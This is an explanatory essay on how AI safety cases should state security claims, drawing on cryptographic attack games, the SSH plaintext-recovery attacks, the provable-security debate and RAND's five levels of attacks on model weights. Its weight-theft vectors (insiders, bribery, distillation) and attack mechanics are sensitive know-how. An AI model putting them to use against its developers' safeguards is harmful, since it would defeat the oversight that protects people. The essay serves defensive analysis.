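# Relative and absolute security as standards for AI safety cases

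## What does it mean to claim that an AI system is secure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI companies and governments have taken up the idea for the most capable AI models. Many of these arguments depend on the claim that the model is secure, meaning that attackers who try to steal it or use it for a forbidden purpose will fail. Absolute security is the claim that no attacker can succeed. Relative security is the weaker claim that attackers in a named group are unlikely to succeed, under stated assumptions and at a stated time. People use "secure" for both, so they can easily defend one claim with evidence for the other.

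### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account may use. Its main claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary dangerous abilities. The evidence consists of test results, consultations with experts on which abilities count as dangerous, and reports from outside red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a system and report what gets through. The setting of use covers who has access, which safeguards are running and how long the case holds. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and supporting software that people build around the model. Once progress has used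 up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch is an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that it would suffice for a real system.

A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines an argument as the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without any reasoning to connect them. The case also has to show an outcome, so listing the good practices that the developer followed is not enough. The reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reviewer otherwise. This includes answering defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them).

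Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases in the United Kingdom to the nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, industries such as energy and transport had relied on design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the spread of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that following rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. The British government's AI Security Institute took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, and Anthropic took its own from the institute. In September 2026 OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),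 the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The September guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and not the later use of the model inside or outside the company.

Feakins and colleagues think that the AI field has adopted the name "safety case" more than the method. In the older industries, engineers develop the safety case alongside the system, from first design to decommissioning, whereas AI developers mostly argue, once the model exists, that nobody has found a problem with it. Buhl and colleagues concede that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues also observe that engineers historically kept safety cases and security cases apart. An AI developer who puts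 a security claim inside a safety case is therefore combining two traditions that developed around different kinds of failure.

### Accident and attack

Suppose a company stores the weights of its best AI model on a cluster of computers. The weights are the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. Protecting them from a disk failure that could destroy them is safety in the engineer's usual sense, while security means protecting them from a thief who could copy them and run the model without the company's restrictions.

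Past failure rates are useful for estimating the risk of accidents because the causes of accidents do not respond to the defence. If a storage system has run for 1,000 days without losing a file, and if the days are independent and alike, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the daily chance of a loss is below about 3 in 1,000. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) observes that engineers often define and strictly bound the environment in which a safety-critical system operates. This allows them to keep the days alike to some extent.

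No such bound follows from 1,000 days without a theft, because a thief searches for the one condition in which the defence fails. A software flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion operations is a small risk until an attacker learns of it. Failure is then nearly certain, because the attacker can trigger the flaw deliberately and repeatedly. There may also have been no theft only because nobody competent had tried yet. A more capable model is more valuable to steal, so it may attract people who ignored the previous one. The count may also be wrong because some thefts went unnoticed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without being detected.

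*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) says the essence of security engineering is that "the Environment actively seeks to invalidate the System's ...". Failures therefore occur even in systems that follow the best engineering practice of their time. The safety case itself can help attackers, because a transparent argument for why a system is safe also shows them its weaknesses, a conflict that *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes.

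Evidence from attempted attacks can stand in for the failure rate. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, defines assurance as a matter of whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system enough, then discusses the difficulty of defining "enough". AISI likewise counts a red team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence, but wants positive reasons to think that the team was well-incentivised and sufficiently capable. Somebody must name the attacker before this evidence can be weighed, because how capable the team needs to be depends on whom it represents. A team of students may be a fair substitute for hobbyists but is a poor one for an intelligence service.

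### The full form of the claim

Written out, a relative security claim reads as follows:

*System S protects asset A against threat class C, with probability at least p, under assumptions H, during period T.*

In symbols: P(no attacker in C compromises A during T | S, H) ≥ p.

In the example, S is the cluster with its guards and software, and A is the weights. A threat class is a group of attackers defined by their resources, skill and access. It is part of a threat model, which states what the defender protects, from whom, and what the defender assumes the attacker can do. Without a threat model, a security case gives a reviewer little to check. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 12 studies that propose to derive secret keys from biological material. Of the 24 security claims it coded, it rated 14 unsupported, 10 partially supported and none fully supported. One recurring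 reason was that the studies gave no attacker model. Many offered statistics showing that an output looked random, but an attacker might still be able to reproduce it.

The probability p applies here to the whole class of attackers, which matters when the class is large. If each of 100 independent attackers has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. A company could therefore truthfully report 99 per cent protection against each attacker while having about a 63 per cent chance of losing the weights.

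A security claim also has to state a probability and a period together. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure how long a system can be expected to remain free of breaches under particular conditions, including attack. They complained that the security levels of their day reflected, at best, the extent of the safeguards. An experiment at Chalmers University in Sweden shows what such a measure might look like. According to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, the researchers asked students to breach a system and found that the times to a breach roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. On that distribution, the chance of surviving t hours of attack is e^(−t/4), which gives 78 per cent for one hour and 14 per cent for eight. So at p = 0.75, the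 system was secure against those students for an hour but not for a working day. The experiment gives no figure for professional attackers.

Work on AI safety cases puts the broader claim about catastrophe in the same form. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the claim as a probability of catastrophe below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1 per cent, during a "deployment window". It proposes that regulators reassess the system before extending the window and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates the case. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and treats a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal conclusion. For security, the period probably has to be shorter than safety engineers are used to because, as *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* notes, security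 arguments must withstand faster change.

H contains the argument's assumptions, and even a mathematical proof can fail to apply if one of them is false. *The HACMS program* recounts the case of CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that its developers had proved correct. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The proof was still sound and useful, since CompCert lacked a kind of bug that Regehr found in all the other compilers.

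Absolute security is the same claim with C unrestricted and p equal to 1. It entails every relative claim about the same system, asset, assumptions and period, because the unrestricted class includes every named class. A relative claim does not entail absolute security.

Even with C and p set to their limits, the claim still depends on H, which can implicitly restrict the attacker. In the US competition for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate, DFC, came with "provable" security. The *Status Report on the First Round* explains that this meant proofs of security against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model, and that other researchers then applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of the cipher. Assumptions can also limit a claim about the security of the weights. If H includes "no administrator takes a bribe", C effectively excludes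 every attacker who would pay one, so a claim about "all attackers" becomes a relative claim.

### One cluster, three attackers

*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, December 2026) reported that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Which attackers would find it harder? Suppose the company in the example does the same and claims security for one year at p = 0.95. The probabilities below are illustrative.

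| Threat class C | Means and access | Chance that the weights stay safe for a year | Claim at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Public tools, spare evenings, no inside access | 0.999 | True |
| Employee | A valid login to the cluster, knowledge of the monitoring | 0.90 | False |
| State | Paid specialists, undisclosed software flaws, recruits inside the company | 0.40 | False |

The cluster is the same in every row. Isolation stops the hobbyist, who has to come in over the internet, but does much less against an employee who works inside the company. If the company required two people to approve any export of the weights, the figure in the employee's row might rise to 0.97, which would make the claim true for employees. The claim might still be false for a state, which can recruit two people or tamper with the hardware before delivery. The company could also make the claim true for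 employees by lowering p to 0.85 without changing the cluster, so checking the value of p is as important as checking the class of attacker.

The choice of attacker class affects the rest of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues give "AI system weights are secure from human actors" as an example of an assumption a developer should justify before turning to how the AI itself behaves. Read literally, "human actors" includes the employees of every intelligence service. By the table's figures, a state has a 0.6 probability of stealing the weights in a year. If one such theft in a hundred led to a catastrophe, theft alone would contribute a risk of 0.6 per cent, six times the example threshold of 0.1 per cent, and evidence about hobbyists would not reduce it.

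### Two standards for judging the claim

A counterexample is a case, observed or described, in which a claimed property fails. It need not involve a break-in. *Defining Information Security* uses counterexamples against the common definition of security as confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, a time-lock protects its contents by making them unavailable, so availability cannot be a necessary part of security. In the example of the weights, an employee who walks out with a copy is a counterexample to "nobody can steal the weights" but not to "hobbyists cannot steal the weights".

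Under the relative standard, a developer may claim security only against named threat classes. The claim has the form "these attackers will probably not get this asset during this period". The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the claimed probability p for that class, given the assumptions and the period, and whether the class fits the system's intended use. A successful attack by someone outside the class does not refute the claim. The standard is often divided into levels, each tied to a stronger threat class or stricter checking than the one before, like the five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights.

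Under the counterexample standard, one coherent and plausible case in which a proposal or claim fails is enough to reject it. The failure need not have happened, and nobody has to estimate how often it would. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, apply this standard to proposed training methods. They test whether a method produces a system with the intended property in every plausible case. The standard would also reject the unqualified claim "the weights are secure" if someone gave a credible account of how a state could copy them, even if no state had ever tried.

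## Can a system be secure without being secure against everything?

Cryptographers faced this question decades before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model, and their answer is yes. All of their guarantees assume some limit on the attacker, including the guarantee for the one-time pad, the cipher people most often call unbreakable.

### Perfect secrecy and its conditions

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave secrecy an exact definition. Let M be the message and Y the ciphertext, the scrambled version that an eavesdropper can read. An encryption method has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext y,

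P(M = m | Y = y) = P(M = m).

Seeing the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no reason to change any belief about the message. The definition puts no limit on computing power.

The one-time pad achieves perfect secrecy. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender combines each message bit with the matching key bit by "exclusive or" (written ⊕), which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by combining the ciphertext with the key in the same way. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. An eavesdropper who tries all 16 possible keys on 1101 gets all 16 possible four-bit messages, one for each key. Because the keys are equally likely, seeing the ciphertext makes no message more likely than it was before. For n bits, P(Y = y | M = m) is 2^−n whatever the message, and Shannon's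 equation follows by Bayes' theorem. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy always requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

In the general form of a security claim, the one-time pad protects asset A (the content of the message) against a class C of attackers with unlimited computing power, for an unlimited period T. It does not protect the message from alteration. Suppose a bank sends "PAY 100" and the attacker knows the format. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the digit 1 is 00110001 and the digit 9 is 00111001. Without breaking the pad's secrecy, the attacker can flip the one differing bit in the encrypted message so that the receiver decrypts "PAY 900".

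The one-time pad's secrecy also depends on the assumptions H. If the sender uses one key for two messages, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the key, leaving m₁ ⊕ m₂, which is often enough to work out both messages. American codebreakers read part of the Soviet intelligence traffic of the 1940s because the Soviets had issued some pad pages twice. The pad is also useless against a thief who photographs the key. So "unbreakable" here means unbreakable by people who only read the ciphertext, whatever their computing power, when the key is random, secret and used once.

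An attacker who guesses a random four-bit message will be right one time in 16. Cryptographers therefore usually measure how much an attack improves on guessing, rather than whether the attacker ever gets the right answer.

### The attack game

Most encryption in daily use protects gigabytes of data with a key of 128 or 256 bits. Shannon's theorem rules out perfect secrecy for such short keys, because an attacker with unlimited time could try them all. Cryptographers therefore limit the attacker's work as well, and since the 1980s they have written the resulting claim as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key:

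1. The challenger picks a random key and tosses a coin.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like and receives the encryptions.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them, chosen by the coin, and returns the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses how the coin fell.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as 2 × P(correct guess) − 1. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses blindly and 1 for one who is always right. An encryption method is secure to the level (t, q, ε) if no attacker limited to t steps of computation and q requests has an advantage greater than ε.

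This version of the game describes a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker chooses messages for the victim to encrypt. Real attackers can sometimes arrange this, for example by sending an email that the victim's server then forwards over an encrypted link. A method that always encrypts the same message in the same way is insecure against this attack, because the attacker can request the encryption of one of the two messages and compare it with the challenge.

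In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. This models servers that respond to whatever arrives over the network. The bit flip that altered the bank's payment also defeats secrecy here. The attacker flips one bit of the challenge and asks for the decryption of the result, which the rules allow because it is a different ciphertext. Flipping the same bit of the decrypted text then recovers the original message. The attacker therefore always wins this game against a one-time pad, even though the pad has perfect secrecy in Shannon's sense.

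For an example of the bound, take a cipher with a 128-bit key. The attacker has a few messages with their encryptions, and so can recognise the right key when trying it. After 2^80 guesses the chance of having found the key is

2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48,

or about 1 in 280 trillion. The number of guesses is not absurd. A million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would make 2^80 guesses in two weeks. The same machines would need about 11 trillion years to try every key. The key is still not beyond the reach of luck, since the very first guess could be correct.

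The figure of 2^−48 holds for attackers who guess keys one by one. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method against AES, the standard cipher for most of the world's traffic, so confidence in AES rests on the fact that many experts have tried and failed to find one. The figure also applies only when the attacker wants one particular key. Suppose that 2^40 users, about a trillion, have each encrypted the same known message, and that the attacker would accept any of their keys. Each guess then has 2^40 chances to match, and the probability of success rises to 2^−8, or 1 in 256. The cipher and the attacker's budget are unchanged, but the asset being protected is now every user's key instead of one user's.

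### What a security proof covers

Cryptographers mostly cannot prove unconditionally that a system is secure, so they prove reductions instead. A reduction shows that anyone who could win the attack game against the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the AI alignment institute MIRI, argues that the usual term for this, "provable security", can mislead non-experts. The proofs do not establish that a system is secure. If somebody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, a correct reduction to factoring remains correct but no longer gives any assurance of security.

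Reductions can also be loose. Suppose a proof shows only that an attacker who makes q requests has an advantage of at most q times the chance of solving the hard problem. If that chance is 2^−48 and the attacker makes 2^40 requests, the proof guarantees only that the advantage is at most 2^−8. The system may be much safer than the proof shows.

The system that people run can also differ from the system in the theorem. SSH (Secure Shell), the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection, is a clear example. In 2002 the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out a flaw in how SSH used cipher block chaining (CBC), as Tadayoshi Kohno acknowledged in *Paper on SSH* (2002), a message to the protocol's working group. In CBC, the sender cuts the message into blocks P₁, P₂ and so on, and combines each block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting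 it: Yᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Yᵢ₋₁). The first block has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value. SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet, which an eavesdropper could see in advance.

In a simplified version of the attack, the attacker suspects that an earlier block Pᵢ was some guess g and knows that the next starting value will be Yₙ. They get the victim to send g ⊕ Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yₙ. The starting value cancels out, so the cipher receives g ⊕ Yᵢ₋₁. If the result equals Yᵢ, the guess was right. This is the kind of chosen-plaintext attack that the game describes.

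In *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) proposed several fixes and proved that the modified versions met strong requirements for secrecy and integrity under chosen-ciphertext attack. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2003) wrote up new encryption methods for the internet's standards body and claimed that the "symmetric cryptographic portion" of a modified application would provably resist a list of named attacks, including chosen-plaintext and chosen-ciphertext attacks. They also recommended how often an application should replace its keys. This was a carefully stated relative claim, limited to part of the system, a set of attacks and, in effect, a period of time.

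Seven years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson described an attack that the proof did not cover. The attack recovered 14 bits of a chosen block of plaintext with probability 2^−14, and 32 bits with probability 2^−18. They confirmed this against OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, with a 128-bit block cipher in CBC mode, the default configuration at the time.

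The attack exploits the length field. Every SSH packet starts with four bytes that state its length, which SSH encrypts to hide the length from eavesdroppers. The receiver has to decrypt and act on these bytes before the rest of the packet arrives, so it can't yet check the integrity tag at the end. The attacker records a ciphertext block Yᵢ whose content they want to know and sends it to the receiver as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length. OpenSSH rejected lengths above roughly 2^18 bytes, so it continued only if the first 14 of those bits were zeros, which happens with probability 2^−14. If the connection stays open, the attacker knows these 14 bits. Combining these with two ciphertext blocks already seen on the network gives the attacker 14 bits of the original text.

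The receiver also checks that the length fits the cipher's 16-byte blocks. This check passes one time in 16, which lowers the probability to 2^−18. The receiver then waits for the number of bytes that the supposed length specifies. The attacker sends them one block at a time and learns all 32 bits from the number of blocks sent before the receiver reports an integrity failure.

Each failed attempt normally ends the connection. If the victim's software reconnects and sends the same secret every time, the attacker needs about 16,000 connections on average to learn 14 bits and about 262,000 to learn 32. The attack is slow and conspicuous, but a 2^−14 chance of success is 17 billion times better than the key-guesser's 2^−48, and the attack requires almost no computation.

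The 2002 theorem remained true, but it assumes an attacker who submits whole packets and receives either a decrypted message or an error. A real attacker can deliver part of a packet and watch how long the receiver waits. Albrecht and colleagues explained why the existing proofs did not cover their attacks. A fresh random starting value for each packet would have stopped Dai's attack but not theirs, because the attacker can send any starting value ahead of the recorded block. As with the CompCert compiler, the failure was in a part of the system that the proof had left out.

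The repair included a better formal model of SSH, which Paterson and Watson presented in 2010 in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*. In their model, the receiver's behaviour depends on what it has decrypted so far, as it does in practice. They applied it to SSH in counter mode, which encrypts a running counter and uses the output like a one-time pad. If an attacker moves a recorded block to a new position, the receiver decrypts it with a different part of the pad, so the length it reads no longer reveals the original text. OpenSSH quickly patched its CBC mode against the specific attack, and many SSH programs made counter mode their default. Developers then added newer encryption methods to OpenSSH. For some time, hardly anyone examined these methods in the SSH setting, where attackers have more options than the standard game gives them.

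### Is "provable security" worth the name?

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised such proofs since 2004. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* reviews fifteen years of their papers on the subject. One of their complaints is that some proofs start from a deficient description of the protocol, and they discuss Bluetooth's "provable security" as an example. Another is that the definition of security can itself be inadequate. Their examples include side channels, which are clues such as the time or electrical power a device uses while it works with a secret key. The ordinary attack game does not let an attacker measure power consumption. Another of their examples, close to the SSH case, is the padding of messages in SSL/TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

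Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP is secure when used with RSA, but users had relied on a flawed proof for seven years.

Goldreich (2006) defended the method in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, writing that it felt "ridiculous" to have to answer the claim that the theorem-proof paradigm is often of limited relevance to cryptography. He accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter of a century of theoretical work. He also objected that they were attacking rigorous analysis itself, with its clear definitions and rules of inference, though they mostly wrote about "provable security", which is only a label for it. *In defense of Provable Security*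 (2013) responds to a later round of the dispute, which began with slides by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. It warns that readers can easily misinterpret his short presentation, and suggests that some of them liked it because they find security proofs hard.

Koblitz and Menezes are right that a reader who took "provably secure" at face value in 2003 would have been misled about what an attacker on the network could do to SSH. But the definitions also made the mistake easy to locate. Bellare and colleagues had written down exactly what their attacker could do, so Albrecht and colleagues could say which ability was missing, and Paterson and Watson could add it. If the claim had been only that SSH was "secure", the attack would have refuted it without showing what to change in the analysis. The proof also ruled out Dai's attack and all others of its kind, including attacks nobody had thought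 of, which no amount of testing could have done.

Some researchers who prove systems secure now also look for mismatches between their formal description and the real system. *Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange* (Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues, 2025) proves the security of the protocols that the messaging service Telegram uses to set up its keys. The researchers worked from Telegram's specifications and the source code of its apps. They document how their formal description differs from reality, so readers can at least see where to look for the next attack.

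### Should incomplete proofs make alignment researchers pessimistic?

Wei Dai, who had found the SSH flaw of 2002, later put this question to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of failure, and he had compared this approach to the early days of modern cryptography. He wrote that cryptographers began by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions. Dai said the comparison had made him much more pessimistic about alignment and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. He also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting a system become superintelligent, and what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident in the definitions and assumptions behind them.

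Dai's question has some force because cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into definitions such as the chosen-ciphertext game, and their problem is far easier to formalise than the behaviour of a learned system.

Christiano replied that he was not sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through concrete cases in which an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists can easily describe hypothetical breaks of practical systems, and the breaks persist because people do not care enough about security to prevent them. He expected that, for almost any deployed system with a supposed proof of security, a layperson with a theoretical background could fairly quickly describe possible attacks that the proof did not exclude. On this view, the failures are unsurprising because a suspicious theorist would have considered them.

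He proposed SSH as a test and set out four possibilities for a modern implementation: the proof has no material weakness, a weakness is already known, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort, or only an expert could find one with significant effort. He guessed that a weakness was already known. If not, he thought a layperson could probably find one that nobody had bothered to publish, because a weakness without a working attack would not interest a journal.

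The attack of 2009 supports him up to a point. The encrypted length field was in the public specification, and a reader who asked what the receiver does before it checks the integrity tag could have found the gap. OpenSSH first responded that the problem appeared substantially similar to a weakness that Bellare and colleagues had described in 2002. That is weak evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because the OpenSSH team had not yet received a detailed technical description, as it complained. Seven years also passed between the proof and the published attack, on one of the most popular cryptographic protocols on the internet, so a gap that anyone could have found can evidently go unexploited, or at least unpublished, for a long time.

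Christiano also asked Dai exactly what they disagreed about. Christiano had written proofs that exclude large classes of attack without trying to cover every possible one, and he understood that people do not expect security proofs to be complete. He asked whether Dai believed that serious onlookers had expected completeness, that a correct and complete proof was impractical, that one was possible but far too expensive, or that cryptography was manageable but AI was harder. If nobody expected the SSH proof to cover partial packets, the 2009 attack is not evidence that careful analysis fails. If cryptographers did expect it, they were wrong about their own model, and alignment researchers, who work with vaguer concepts, should expect to be wrong more often.

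Christiano also had doubts about the analogy itself. Cryptographers take the attacker as given, but he argued that the aim in alignment is more to avoid creating an adversary in the first place, meaning an AI system that plans how to pursue goals its developers did not intend. He was not sure whether the two problems behave the same way, or how much the difference mattered.

For alignment, he wanted proofs of the key properties that people can prove, along with much other work. Researchers should show how the system could fail if an assumption were false. They should also make the training procedure as bad as their argument allows, then test the result. In this plan, a proof is one piece of evidence among several, roughly as it is for cryptographers.

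Neither Dai nor Christiano dwelt on what happens after a break, which seems to be the most important difference between cryptography and AI safety. SSH's users survived the 2009 attack, and afterward developers changed the software and theorists changed the model, which made the next proof better. Learning from breaks in this way works well as long as the breaks are survivable. Where one failure could be irreversible, a proof that excludes most attacks still lowers the risk, but nobody can count on a chance to correct the model. To that extent Dai's pessimism seems justified, even if Christiano is right that a determined theorist could have predicted most of the failures in cryptography.

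### When a relative claim means something

A security claim that covers only some attackers can be empty. For example, "This lock is secure against everyone who fails to open it" is true of every lock. The history of cryptography suggests three conditions for avoiding this.

The developer has to fix the class of attackers in advance. Otherwise the developer can declare each successful attack out of scope afterwards, and no evidence could count against the claim. Bellare and colleagues did this in the definitions they published in 2002, so in 2009 everyone could check why the new attack did not contradict the theorem. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, likewise proposes to design systems so that "adversaries in a specified class" provably cannot break specified safety criteria.

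The class also has to cover what real attackers can do. The SSH proof let its attacker request decryptions at will, which few people can do, but it didn't account for sending half a packet, which is possible for anyone who controls a network connection. A model that overestimates attackers overall may still omit the one ability they use. Omohundro's list of worries shows how wide the class would have to be for infrastructure. It includes hardware that leaks signals to sensors and people whom an attacker manipulates, as well as flaws in software and mathematics. He thinks formal proofs are the only practical way to get such assurances, but the formal models would then have to describe chips and people accurately, and side channels show how difficult that is for chips alone.

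Finally, other people must be able to test the claim. Repeated trials cannot confirm a probability of 2^−48, since even one success would take hundreds of trillions of attempts on average, each with 2^80 guesses. Cryptographers instead test the assumption behind the number by asking skilled people to find an attack faster than guessing, using only the powers that the game allows. They often begin with a weakened version of the cipher to see how much margin the full version has. AES, for example, scrambles its input in a series of rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* discusses two recent results from the AI model Claude Mythos, an attack on the signature scheme HAWK and an improved attack on reduced-round AES. The HAWK attack succeeds within hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the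 code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed, and nobody can check it just by running it. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to judge whether the theorem as written matches the claim that readers think it proves.

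## How are graded security levels defined?

A published scale of security levels is one way to specify in advance which attackers to consider, but "level 3" can mean different things on different scales. Some standards grade the attacker a system should withstand, some grade how strictly evaluators have checked it, and others grade the features it must have. A high level on one kind of scale implies little about the level on another. RAND's scale for AI model weights grades by attacker, and later proposals for securing frontier AI have used it.

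### Attackers, checks and features

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. It grades security by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means, from people with few resources, general skills and little motivation. Level 3 covers attackers who use sophisticated means, know control systems, and have moderate resources and motivation. Level 4 covers highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. A product certificate normally means that the product can support protection at the certified level if the plant's engineers configure it properly. The standard calls this the product's capability and has a separate term for the level the plant achieves.

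Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, which mainly grade how rigorously a product is checked. At EAL1, the lowest, a laboratory tests whether the product functions as described. EAL2 adds an examination of the product's structure, EAL3 more methodical testing, and EAL4 a methodical review of the design. EAL5 requires a semi-formal design, EAL6 semi-formal verification of it, and EAL7 a formally verified design. At the higher levels, the testers also have to simulate stronger attackers. A document called the security target lists the threats, the assumptions and the functions to check, and an EAL4 certificate means that a laboratory checked the product against that document with the rigour of that level. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002, on the assumption that its users were well managed and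 not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but it did not mean that Windows 2000 was "fairly secure against hackers".

FIPS 140-3, a 2019 American standard, grades the features of cryptographic modules, the chips or programs that hold keys and encrypt data. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and ordinary production-grade components. A level 2 module must show signs of tampering, such as a broken seal, and check the operator's role. At level 3, it must identify the individual operator and erase its secret keys when someone opens the cover. At level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature. A certificate means that an accredited laboratory tested the module and that the American and Canadian authorities accepted the result.

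The certificate does not cover the product around the module. In 2010 the German firm SySS unlocked encrypted USB sticks from several manufacturers, although the sticks had level 2 certificates under the previous version of the standard. The program that checked the password ran on the user's computer and always sent the stick the same unlocking string, so SySS could send that string without knowing the password or breaking the encryption.

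In the general form of a security claim, an IEC 62443 level describes the attacker class C, and a FIPS 140-3 level describes part of the system S. An EAL describes how thoroughly evaluators checked a claim whose attackers and assumptions are defined in the security target. None of these levels specifies a probability p or a period T.

### Five sizes of attack

RAND (2024) published its scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. General frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the American standards agency NIST, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts this approach where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But companies that set their own requirements can differ widely on what counts as secure, and the theft of a dangerous model could harm people far outside the company. RAND therefore proposed common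 levels, which also fit the voluntary policies in which AI companies tie security measures to a model's risk. The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not sabotage of a model or misuse through its normal interface.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists, security staff at AI companies and people who study insider threats, and defined five categories of operational capacity (OC) with the experts' help. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the categories in full.

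| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
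| OC3, insiders | An employee with far fewer resources | Not stated | Access to sensitive resources | A disgruntled senior researcher |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied experience, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state help such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | A few top-priority state operations |

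The categories classify operations rather than attackers, so the same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The maximum budget for an OC5 operation is 100 times that for an OC4 operation. A claim to be secure "against states" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says how badly it assumes the state wants the weights.

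### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many involve software flaws or stolen passwords. Others include bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering with supplies and a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains a copy on the original model's answers.

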